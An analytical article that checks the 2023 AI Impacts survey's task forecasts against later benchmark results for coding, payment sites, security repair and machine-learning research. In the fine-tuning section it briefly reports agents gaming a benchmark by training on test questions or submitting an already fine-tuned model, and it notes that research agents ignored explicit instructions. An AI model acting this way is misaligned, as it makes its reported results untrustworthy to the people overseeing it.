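# The 39 task forecasts in the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, and how they have turned out

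## What the survey asked, and how to tell whether a task has been met

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI polled 2,778 AI researchers about the pace and consequences of progress in their field. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in October 2023, after similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. In one block of questions, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 concrete tasks, including folding laundry, building a website that takes payments, writing a bestselling novel and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Several of the forecast dates fell within five years of the survey, and there is now a good deal of public evidence to check them against.

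*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the survey's full results. It appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, nearly two years after its preprint.

### Who answered

AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed, according to its project page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, defends that rate as ordinary because, although an analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, only about 10% is expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward.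 The invitation described the subject only vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions about AI would have little influence on whether they took part.

The sample is still unrepresentative in some ways. Grace and colleagues looked up public details of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the others, and authors with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. The shortage of industry researchers matters more for the task questions than for most of the survey, because those questions are about what the richest laboratories could do, and many of those laboratories belong to companies. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, reports that the survey team thinks researchers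 at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at the six venues. It is unknown whether this under-representation affected the task forecasts, or in which direction.

Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, chosen at random, so each task received around 250 estimates. Largely different people estimated any two tasks, so a one-year gap between two tasks' dates should not carry much weight. Grace and colleagues also point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Grace advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

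### What "feasible" means

The survey counted a task as feasible for AI if a lab with as much money and computing power as any could get it working in under a year, should it decide to try. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

Under this definition, a task can be feasible even if nobody has ever done it. A video game that no lab cares about, for example, may stay unbeaten for a decade after a lab could have built a program to beat it. Cost and demand don't matter either, and the system doesn't have to be general-purpose or available to buy. A program that a lab built for this one task would count, unless the wording of the task rules it out. If a chatbot on sale today fails at a task, that is only weak evidence that the task is infeasible, because a well-funded team might build something better within a year.

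A demonstration establishes only the latest date by which a task became feasible. Suppose a company shows a working system in June 2026 after eight months of work. The task was feasible by October 2025 at the latest, because the company started that month and finished in less than a year. It may have been feasible well before that if other labs could have done the same but did not try. A public success before the predicted date therefore proves that the task became feasible earlier than predicted, but if the date passes without one, that proves little unless people have tried hard and failed.

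### From three answers to one date

For each of the four tasks, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2035. The team threw out answers in which the probability fell in later years, which is impossible, and replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years. It then fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with adjustable shape and scale, to each respondent's three pairs. The fitted curve rises from zero at the date of the survey towards 100%, and gives a probability for every year, including years the respondent didn't mention. Finally, the team averaged the probabilities from all the curves for a task, year by year, to produce the aggregate forecast. The year in which this forecast passes 50% is the task's 50% date.

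Averaging heights is different from averaging dates, and a small example shows by how much. Take two respondents whose curves are exponential, the simplest kind of gamma. One thinks the task has an even chance of being feasible within 2 years, the other within 20. After t years their probabilities are

- first respondent: 1 − 2^(−t/2)
- second respondent: 1 − 2^(−t/20)

The mean of the two medians is 11 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% at about 5.2 years, when 2^(−t/2) + 2^(−t/20) = 1. At that point the first respondent's probability is 83.5% and the second's is 16.5%. By year 11 the averaged curve is at about 65%.

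If a third respondent agrees with the second, the averaged curve passes 50% after about 9.1 years, even though two of the three people put an even chance at 20 years. A minority who expect a task to be feasible very soon can therefore make the 50% date much earlier than the year by which half of the researchers expected it to be feasible.

Averaging respondents' probabilities for each year limits the effect of extreme answers, which can dominate a plain average of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reworked the 2023 data on when there would be an even chance that machines could do every human occupation. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers or said "never". If one respondent in ten says "never", the average probability cannot rise above 90%, but it still reaches 50%,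 though later, when the other respondents' average reaches about 56%.

Adamczewski also considered taking the median of the curves instead of the mean, which considerably changed the results for the questions on human-level AI and on whole occupations. In each case the median curve was below the mean curve at first and above it later. He chose the median for his own summary, with very low confidence that it was the better choice. His work therefore shows that the published dates depend on a choice that could reasonably have been different, but it does not justify discarding them.

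His second complaint is that the fitted curves have only two parameters, so they generally can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Some fit poorly. In one case, a respondent gave 90% for a date 150 years away, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This probably has little effect on the 50% dates. In the worst fits he shows, all from people who named years for 10%, 50% and 90%, the curve misses one of the outer points but stays close to the middle one. Using curves that match all three points made little difference to the aggregates he studied.

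### Two forms of the question

Each respondent gave the three pairs under one of two framings, which stayed the same throughout. Half got the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they filled in the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-years framing, in which they filled in the probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years from the survey.

In principle, both forms of the question should elicit the same belief, but the fixed-years framing systematically gives later dates. The gap is easiest to see in a question outside the 39 tasks, about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues found a 50% date 34 years away in the fixed-years framing and 17 years away in the other. Adamczewski gives another example, the occupation of shop assistant. Among respondents asked for the probability that a machine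 could do the whole job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

The fixed-years framing is also weak for tasks that looked close in 2023, because its first date is ten years away. If a respondent answers 90%, 99% and 100% for the three dates, an exponential curve with a median of 3 years fits almost perfectly. If the second answer were 100% instead of 99%, a steeper gamma curve with a median of nearly 7 years would fit just as well. A one-point change in an answer about 2043 can therefore move the forecast from 2026 to 2030, and people do not choose single percentage points carefully. For near dates, half of the data therefore depends largely on the shape of the gamma curves between year zero and year ten.

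Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, according to the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which gives the two equal weight. Every 50% date is therefore a compromise between a set of earlier answers and a set of later ones. A task that arrives a year or two before its 50% date may have arrived when the group that gave the earlier answers expected it.

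### Old tasks, new tasks and the headline number

Of the 39 tasks, 32 had already been in the 2022 survey, and most of their wording goes back to 2016. It shows its age. One task on recognising objects comes with the remark that deep networks often need hundreds of examples, and the one on the board game Go compares the number of games that DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol had played. The other seven were new in 2023:

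- building a payment website
- fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further, to improve it at something)
- finding and repairing a security flaw
- replicating a machine-learning paper
- carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics
- installing the electrical wiring in a house

The team kept all the tasks from the 2016 survey, including any that its members thought AI had already achieved. That was sensible for comparing one survey with the next. But a gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the aggregate forecast can only reach 50% after that day. A task that AI could already do in October 2023 therefore has a later 50% date and will look as if it was achieved early.

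The headline finding for the whole block is that 33 of the 39 tasks had a 50% date within ten years. Grace and colleagues put it as all but six. The preprint has a slip at this point. Grace and colleagues wrote there that all but four tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, which would make 35. Further down the same page they list the tasks that would take longer, and there are six of them:

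| Task | Years from 2023 to an even chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

The chart of all the forecasts in the journal version shows the same six beyond the ten-year mark, so the correct number is 33. For the remaining tasks, the paper gives the 50% dates only as dots on a chart, without figures. Dates marked "about" in the following sections are read from that chart. The chart also has a bar for each task, running from the year the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. Many of these bars are wide. They show how unsure and how divided the respondents were, not the error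 in the estimate of their average view.

### Who decides whether a task has been met

The survey had no resolution rules like those of a forecasting tournament or betting market, and no designated judge. No official verdicts are known to have appeared since. AI Impacts' project page, last updated in July 2025, explains the questions and forecasts but does not list which tasks AI has achieved. Grace's October 2025 reply to critics is about recruitment, bias and the worth of expert guesses. A reanalysis that AI Impacts announced on its blog in December 2024 provided new charts and open code. The group did not publish its next survey, from December 2024, until September 2026. Portfolio's account of that survey includes its forecasts of human-level AI and estimates of catastrophic risk, but no list of tasks achieved.

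The verdicts in the following sections are therefore unofficial. AI Impacts has not approved them, and a reader who prefers other rules may come to other results. There are five:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | A public result satisfies every clause of the task's wording. |
| Probably met | No public result satisfies every clause, but the evidence suggests that a leading lab could do it within a year. |
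| Disputed | Somebody claims to have met the task, but the claim is unverified or informed people disagree about it. |
| Not met | Serious attempts exist, with measured results, and they fall short of the wording. |
| Untested | No serious attempt is known, and related results do not settle the matter. |

"Met" is a stricter test than "feasible" because somebody must have done the task and shown it. An untested task may well be feasible, so the number of tasks met is a lower limit on the number that were feasible. "Probably met" is closest to the survey's own definition and takes more judgment than the others.

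A task came early if it was met before its 50% date, and it is late if that date has passed and it is still unmet. An unmet task whose date has not passed is neither early nor late.

Most of the difficulty in judging whether a task has been met comes from small details of wording. Some descriptions include "any" or "all", so a single failure can mean the task has not been met. Others compare the system with a human, and it matters greatly whether that human is a novice, a typical adult, an expert or the best in the world. A few limit how much the system may practice, for example to 20 minutes of play. The seven new tasks, with slight variations, rule out further human help once the work has begun.

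The LEGO task, for example, requires a system that can physically assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, using robot hardware that wasn't designed for the purpose. If a lab filmed two ordinary robot arms building twenty sets of moderate size without a mistake, that would be enough on a lenient reading, because the robot evidently builds LEGO sets and few people would insist on seeing it build every one. A strict reading would also require evidence that the arms could manage sets with thousands of pieces and very small parts, because "any" includes them. The rules above follow the strict reading for "met", so this robot would be rated "probably met" if the larger sets seemed to need only more time. If the lab had tried the larger sets and the arms had kept dropping the small parts, the verdict would be "not met".

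## Software: a payment website, a security repair and simple code

Four of the 39 tasks involve writing or repairing programs, and the researchers gave them very different dates. They expected AI to write simple Python code before it could do any other task in the survey. They expected the security repair to come last among the 33 tasks that they gave at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

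| Task | 50% date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment website | 2028 or earlier | Probably met |
| Find and repair a security flaw | 2033 or earlier, last of the 33 | Probably met |
| Write simple Python code | 2028 or earlier, first of all 39 | Met before the survey |
| Learn to sort longer lists | After the payment website, by 2033 | Disputed |

Grace and colleagues state a year only for the payment website. The other limits follow from the order of the tasks in their chart, which runs from the earliest 50% date to the latest. The chart also gives no figures for the 25–75% ranges.

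### The payment website

The AI must take a set of specifications and, without further human input, build a website from scratch that can process payments, including "the frontend, backend, and secure payment integration". The frontend runs in the customer's browser, the backend runs on the site's own server, and the integration connects both to a payment company such as Stripe or Alipay.

In a typical integration, the server opens a payment for a certain amount with the payment company. The customer pays through the company's form or app, and the company notifies the server that the money has arrived. The server must check that the notice is genuine and the amount correct, and must fulfil the order only once, even if the notice arrives twice. A site without these checks can appear to work in a demonstration, but if it relies on the customer's browser to confirm payment, it may send out goods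 that nobody has paid for.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models could build web applications from scratch, including the frontend and backend, given a written description. Each model had up to five hours per application, with a terminal, a browser and test versions of outside services, including Stripe. A separate AI agent then opened the finished site and worked through 6 to 23 scripted sequences of actions, such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. A sequence passed if at least 90% of its steps worked.

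The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the sequences. It did much worse where the site had to take payments:

| Services the site needed | Sites | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 71% | 64% |
| Email only | 4 | 55% | 46% |
| Payments only | 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Payments and email | 7 | 30% | 42% |

Across the nine payment sites, this works out at about 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nine sites is a small sample, and the low scores do not prove that payments were the problem. A site that takes payments usually also needs accounts, orders and several kinds of user, and each of these can go wrong. Among the failures in sites that did start, Tran and colleagues classed 47% as missing features and 20% as problems with logging in or getting the right permissions. They had no category for payments. The testing agent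 agreed with human testers on 86% of steps, so it probably marked some working sequences as failures.

One result in the same benchmark suggests that a determined lab could do better fairly quickly by making its agent test its work, which is easy to do. Models that opened their own site in the browser more often while building it tended to score higher (the correlation was 0.72). GPT-5.2 did so about 26 times per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so about 9 times and scored 37.9%. This is only a correlation, so the extra testing may not have caused the higher scores.

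Agents do far better at integrating payments when the rest of the site already exists. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* (Liang and Ho) describes a benchmark that Stripe made from 11 coding environments, each with existing code and, where needed, a database. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on the four tasks involving both frontend and backend. In one of them, the agent had to replace an old card form with a newer checkout page, then use test money to buy something through it. The automated checks tested whether Stripe had a matching payment record.

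The 92% and 38% scores come from different tasks with different scoring, so they can't be compared directly. Still, the older of the two Claude models got the higher score, as one would expect if connecting a site to Stripe is now easier than building the rest of the site.

**"Secure".** Tran and colleagues did not look for security flaws, and they warn that a site can pass their tests without being secure. The best evidence on this clause is *Alipay-PIBench* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which comes from Alipay's parent company. It tested six models on 18 tasks based on nine existing projects. In half of the tasks, the agent had to add an Alipay payment method to an application. In the other half, it had to protect an existing basic payment connection against forged or repeated notices, unusual transaction states and improper refunds. The score is the share of requirements met, with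 double weight for tests that run several parts of the site together.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 91.4% when it had Alipay's written guidance and about 85% when it did not. Its results for the two kinds of task were close:

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Making payments work | Making them safe |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| With guidance | 92.6% | 90.2% |

Security was therefore not clearly harder for this model than basic function. With guidance, it met every safety requirement for one product, payment by QR code. Its worst results were for a booking app whose customers had always paid offline, where it met 77% of the basic requirements and 66% of the safety requirements. According to Ying and colleagues, agents had trouble there because they had to add a way to pay, a record of payments and a confirmation step to an application not designed for online payment. An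 agent building a new site can plan for payments from the start, but it also has to write everything else.

The word "secure" determines whether the verdict can be "met", though not because models are especially bad at security. Neither study covers the whole wording, because Tran and colleagues didn't test the security of the sites that models built from scratch, and Ying and colleagues didn't run their security tests on such sites. Even an average of 90% would not settle the question, because a single missing check can be enough to lose money. Liang and Ho count a mostly correct integration as a failure for the same reason.

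**Without more input from humans.** None of the three benchmarks allowed human input once the agent had started. Before that, Tran and colleagues chose the programming tools and told the models to test their sites, and Alipay wrote its guidance. The task's wording allows this, since it only rules out further input after the specifications.

Agents working alone let through small errors that a human developer would have caught in seconds. In Stripe's tests, some agents asked an upgraded site about customers who did not exist, received an error message and took it as proof that the site worked. Another agent accidentally moved the cursor out of a checkout form, could no longer type, and gave up, although refreshing the page would have solved the problem.

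Stripe's staff differ in how much they trust such work. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna claims that agents are now fully capable of writing code and connecting it to services like Stripe on their own. Banna leads the product that the post announces and supports the claim mostly with figures on how much agents use Stripe's documentation and tools, which measure demand rather than quality. In Stripe's *Reading the signals*, an adviser who reviews integrations for large customers is more cautious, saying that the demonstration passes and most of the work is right, but gaps remain. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, agents consistently recommend an older and needlessly complicated way of taking payments, probably because they learned it from outdated material. That makes a site harder to maintain, but it does not by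 itself make it unsafe.

The verdict is **probably met**. The task asks for "a website" rather than any website a client might want, so a small shop with one product and a checkout page hosted by the payment company would count. To build one, a lab could give its agent the payment company's guidance, make it test every step in a browser, have a second agent review the security, and keep the best of several attempts. None of this needs a person once the specifications are provided, and all of it looks like much less than a year's work.

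A reader who takes "a set of specifications" to include large, complicated sites could fairly answer "not met", given the 38% figure. But that figure is for models from early 2026, and newer ones have since come out. To change the verdict to "met", someone would need to have an agent build a payment site from scratch and have independent security testers examine it.

### Finding and repairing a security flaw

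In this task, the AI must find and repair a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. It gets a one-sentence description and no other human input. Open-source code is public, so anyone can study it and propose a repair.

The task as worded is easier than it sounds. One flaw in one project is enough, even a minor one. The AI may be free to choose the project, depending on the one-sentence request. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, don't have to accept the repair. But the AI must both find the flaw and repair it. A tool that only reports possible flaws does not qualify, nor does one that only repairs a flaw a person has pointed out.

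DARPA, the research agency of the US military, organised the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest on almost exactly this problem. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws that DARPA had planted in the code and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11.

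The real flaws matter most here because the task is about a flaw in the project itself. A planted flaw exists only in the contest's copy of the program, and whoever planted it knows that it can be found. Eleven repairs is a small number, but the task's wording requires only one.

Companies have since begun using AI regularly for similar work, with people checking the results. Google announced in October 2025 that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security repairs to open-source projects over six months. Google's researchers reviewed each repair before sending it to the maintainers. In early 2026 Anthropic's staff checked flaws that Claude had found in the Firefox browser before reporting them to Mozilla, which develops Firefox. Firefox is well above the threshold of 100,000 users. Because people reviewed the work before submitting it, both programmes are weaker evidence than DARPA's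 contest that AI can meet the "no more input" clause, but they are better evidence that the repairs are good enough for real use.

The verdict is **probably met**. DARPA's finalists worked without help once the contest had begun, but they started with more than a one-sentence description, because the organisers had picked the programs and prepared them for automated testing. A well-funded lab could close that gap with little work, as an agent can download a popular program and set up the tests itself. The contest took place less than two years after the survey, and the researchers had expected 32 other tasks to come first. Their forecast for this task seems to have been the least accurate of the four software forecasts.

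### Simple Python code

The Python task dates from 2016. The AI must write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms like quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. It gets only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of quicksort sorting particular lists. Under the survey's wording, the AI must write code that sorts lists, not just be able to sort them.

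An example of quicksort at work might look like this:

- The list is 5, 2, 8, 1, 6.
- Take the first number, 5. Put the smaller numbers (2, 1) before it and the larger ones (8, 6) after it.
- Do the same with each part: 2, 1 becomes 1, 2, and 8, 6 becomes 6, 8.
- The result is 1, 2, 5, 6, 8.

From a few such examples, the AI has to work out the general rule and write it down, for instance like this:

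```python
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    first, *rest = items
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < first]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x >= first]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [first] + quicksort(larger)
```

In 2016 this task tested whether a system could discover an algorithm. Few people then expected a program to learn to code from most of the public code on the internet, and a system trained without quicksort would have had to infer it from the examples. Today's language models have been trained on many copies of quicksort, so they can match the examples to the method and write out a version learned in training.

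Whether that counts depends on what "given only" means. It most naturally describes what the AI receives when it is asked for the code, because the survey's limits on training are explicit and the Python task has none. One of the Atari tasks, for example, allows just 20 minutes of play and no knowledge specific to the game. If "given only" covered everything the system ever learned from, no ordinary language model could pass.

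On that reading the task is **met**, and was met before the survey took place. Levermore (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reviewed the tasks in the 2016 survey and judged that AI had achieved this one by February 2023. He calls his judgments somewhat subjective, but this one is now hard to dispute. Liang and Ho write that the best models can solve most well-defined coding problems, from single functions to restructuring whole files, and a seven-line sorting function is among the easiest of these.

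The 2016 respondents were too cautious. Their median answer gave AI an even chance of doing the task within ten years, by 2026. The 2023 forecast can't be judged in the same way, because AI could already do the task by then, and it would count as early whatever the respondents answered.

### Sorting lists longer than any in training

The last task sounds similar, but it requires the AI to learn to "efficiently sort lists of numbers much larger than in any training set used", and to do so "without being given the form of the solution".

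Suppose a neural network trains on thousands of lists of up to 20 numbers, each paired with its sorted version, and is then given a list of 1,000 numbers. It will sort the longer list correctly only if it has learned a procedure that works at any length, rather than patterns that work only for short lists. The survey compares this task with addition, which a type of network called the Neural GPU had learned in this general way by 2015.

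The word "efficiently" also rules out some simple methods. Sorting 1,000 numbers by comparing every possible pair takes 499,500 comparisons, while quicksort needs about 11,000 on average. A network that has to compare every pair has learned to sort, but not efficiently enough to count.

The clause about the form of the solution is there because of an earlier success. The survey notes that another kind of network, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, could already sort lists longer than those it had trained on. But it had learned from records of a sorting program's individual steps, which contain much of the answer. The task allows examples of sorted lists but not a demonstration of how to sort them.

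A language model that writes a sorting program therefore does not meet this wording. The program will sort a list of any length, but the model's training data included sorting programs and explanations of them, which gave it the form of the solution even more directly. The Python task tests the ability to write such a program, which its wording distinguishes from the ability to sort. For the list task, a network would have to learn the procedure from sorted examples alone. A system that tried out programs by itself, and was told only whether each result was in order, might also qualify.

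Levermore also counted this task as achieved by February 2023. On the strict reading, the task requires a system that learned without traces or sorting code, so language models do not show that it has been achieved, however well they write programs. The verdict is **disputed**. A simple, cheap and fair test would be to train a network from scratch on short lists, then measure its errors and the number of steps it takes on lists a hundred times as long.

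The 2016 respondents thought list sorting was the easier of the two sorting tasks, with a median forecast of five years, compared with ten for the Python code. By 2023 the order had reversed, and the Python code came first among all 39 tasks while list sorting came 23rd. This is probably because most researchers had by then seen chatbots write working code, whereas a network that discovers sorting for itself had little practical use, since any programmer or chatbot can write the program.

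## Machine-learning research: fine-tuning a model, replicating a paper, writing one

Three of the seven tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 are part of the respondents' own work. Most respondents had probably fine-tuned a model, tried to replicate someone else's result and written a paper. They expected AI to become able to do these tasks in that order, with long gaps in between.

| Task | 50% date | Verdict |
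|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | 2028 or earlier, 18th of the 39 | Met |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Probably met |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 2042 | Not met |

Grace and colleagues give no figures for the 25–75% ranges here either. Respondents expected full automation of their own occupation, AI researcher, to come later than any of the 39 tasks, so they evidently thought the job involved more than writing one acceptable paper.

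### Fine-tuning a language model

The AI gets a one-sentence description of the task. It must download an open-source language model and fine-tune it without further human input, so that the model improves on "some predetermined benchmark metric".

This is a low bar. The wording sets no minimum improvement, so a rise from 40% to 42% would count, as long as it wasn't due to chance. The model can stay the same or even get worse at other tasks.

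*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a harder version of this task. Each agent received a small base model and a benchmark on which to improve it. A base model has learned to continue text but is poor at following instructions. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (turning a request into a correctly written command for another program). The agent had ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used for training AI. It could search the web, but it got no starter code, training data or advice on method.

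In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at programming:

- It tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems.
- It found training data online and wrote a training program, with a filter to keep out problems from the benchmark itself.
- It started training on about 203,000 examples. After nearly six hours the run was only 38% complete and hit a time limit.
- It cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and repaired a missing file that stopped the new model from loading. The model now solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
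- With 48 minutes left, it trained once more on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%.

The whole run cost $4.62 in fees for the use of Claude. Across all the base models, the best agent in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6:

| | Average of seven benchmarks | Function calling | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 1.7% | 45.0% |
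| Base models after training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 75.9% | 41.0% |
| Developers' own fine-tuned versions | 51.1% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

The second row is a reason for caution. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples can fix much of that without any training. In school mathematics, the examples helped slightly more than Claude's training did, so part of what the agents achieved was rather basic. But the survey's task only requires an improvement, and in function calling, where examples barely helped, the training helped a great deal.

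Cheating could also explain high scores. Some agents trained the model on the test questions, or downloaded and submitted a version that the developer had already fine-tuned. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for such cases and gave every flagged run the base model's score. This check may have missed some cheating, but in the run described above, an agent improved a model while deliberately avoiding the test questions.

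Agents have since become much better at this. *TrainExplorer* (2026) presents a new system for automated fine-tuning and includes November 2026 results for general-purpose agents on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. The base model scored 4.5% and the developer's own version 44.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap, and in function calling it beat the developer's version by 93.5% to 84.0%. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had closed about 36% of the average gap across all four base models, so the comparison is rough. The testers had no reason to inflate GPT-5.6 Sol's score, because it was a competitor to their new system.

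Several groups have also built systems specifically for the benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes some that organise the search for training data and one that takes the agent through set stages of planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks so that a model can learn the skill instead of relying on a better framework around it.

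The verdict is **met**, by March 2026 at the latest. The agents had more than a one-sentence description, since they also had a list of rules and a scoring program. But the rules only restricted them, and a "predetermined" metric implies that somebody has already decided how to measure it. In DARPA's security contest, by contrast, the organisers' preparation did some of the work that the task leaves to the AI. Fine-tuning came early, by about two years if the 50% date was close to 2028.

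### Replicating a published paper

For the replication task, the AI gets a study from a leading machine-learning conference and must replicate it without further human input. The replication must meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, a recurring event in which researchers, many of them students, check published work.

The question links to the 2022 edition of the Challenge. Participants chose a paper, tested its central claims and wrote a report. Reviewers assessed the reports, and the journal ReScience C published those that passed. Participants could use the original authors' code or write their own, didn't have to repeat every experiment, and could conclude that a claim did not hold. "Replicating" a study in this sense means checking it competently and reporting the result clearly, and the Challenge had no numerical pass mark.

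*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, is a stricter test in some respects. It had agents reproduce 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference from scratch, without the original code. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts.

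These percentages are hard to translate into "replicated" or "not replicated" because each is a weighted average of marks on many requirements. Each paper's authors helped write a marking scheme that divides the work into parts, then smaller parts, and finally single requirements that a submission either meets or fails. A language model marks these requirements, some of which concern the code, some whether it ran, and some whether the results agree with the paper.

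If correct code earns half the marks for a paper, an agent that writes all the code but never gets it to run would score 50% without testing any of the paper's claims. Another agent might run the central experiment properly, ignore everything else and score 40%. Only the second agent would have the basis for a report for the Challenge. The human scores also suggest that the percentage is a poor measure of replication, since people with the right training fell far short of 100% in the time they had.

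PaperBench also has a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, and results on the two are easy to confuse. According to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), Code-Dev assesses only whether the code looks correct, without running it or verifying any results. A high score on Code-Dev would be evidence of programming ability but not of replication.

The PaperBench scores above come from models that are several generations old. Later agents are good at getting other people's research code to work. In CORE-Bench, an agent is given the code and data from a published study, and it must run the code and answer questions about the output. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved in December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% once his team corrected marking errors. The studies come from several sciences and the agent doesn't have to write a report, so CORE-Bench covers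 only part of the task. Like CORE-Bench, though, the Challenge allowed participants to start from the authors' code.

Agents can now also build and run their own experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work for six days on each of two research questions. The agents reviewed the literature, got rented processors working again after repeated crashes, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote papers with code to reproduce every result. People had to fix one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle themselves. Before the experiment, eleven collaborators predicted whether the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve, and nine expected that they would.

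The agents' papers, discussed under the next task, were poor, but mostly for reasons that matter less in a replication. The agents chose weak datasets and gave up on good hypotheses too soon, whereas a replication takes its hypothesis, data and method from the original paper. They also ignored explicit instructions, which would still harm a replication, and wrote so obscurely that a reviewer might reject a sound replication because of its report alone.

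The verdict is **probably met**. A leading lab could give its agent a paper and the authors' code, have it test the central claims, and use a second agent to make the report readable. That looks like less than a year's work. But no agent is known to have put such a report through the Challenge's review, so this verdict relies more on inference than the fine-tuning verdict does. Someone who thinks the task requires success on any paper the agent is given, without the authors' code, could reasonably want far better PaperBench scores before calling it met. If the verdict is right, the task became feasible at least nine years before its 50% date.

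### Researching and writing a paper

In the hardest of the three tasks, the AI gets one sentence describing a research question in machine learning. Again without more human input, it must do a study that helps answer the question and write a paper on it "of a quality that could be accepted" at one of the field's leading conferences.

Two AI-written papers have done well in blind peer review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. Neither satisfies the whole wording.

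| System | Where reviewers accepted it | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana AI) | A workshop at ICLR 2025 | Chose which papers to submit |
| Zochi (Intology) | The main proceedings of ACL 2025 | Helped with the manuscript, internal review and replies to reviewers |

Sakana submitted three papers to a workshop, with the organisers' agreement. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. This result does not meet the "leading conference" clause, because a workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference and usually accepts a much larger share of submissions.

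The main ACL conference accepted Zochi's paper, but people helped after the research had begun, which the task rules out. The report of the acceptance also comes from Intology itself. AI Impacts did not draw its sample from ACL, a leading conference in computational linguistics, but ACL publishes a lot of machine learning, and few people would reject the claim because of the venue alone.

Conference reviewing is so inconsistent that one acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

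The two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers, and only 12 or 13 papers are accepted by both. Each committee then rejects about half of the other's choices, and they disagree on about 25 papers in total.

Because reviewing is noisy, a company can also get a mediocre paper accepted by submitting many. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Writing papers automatically is cheap, and the company can announce the success without mentioning the rejections. Sakana deserves credit for reporting that it had submitted three.

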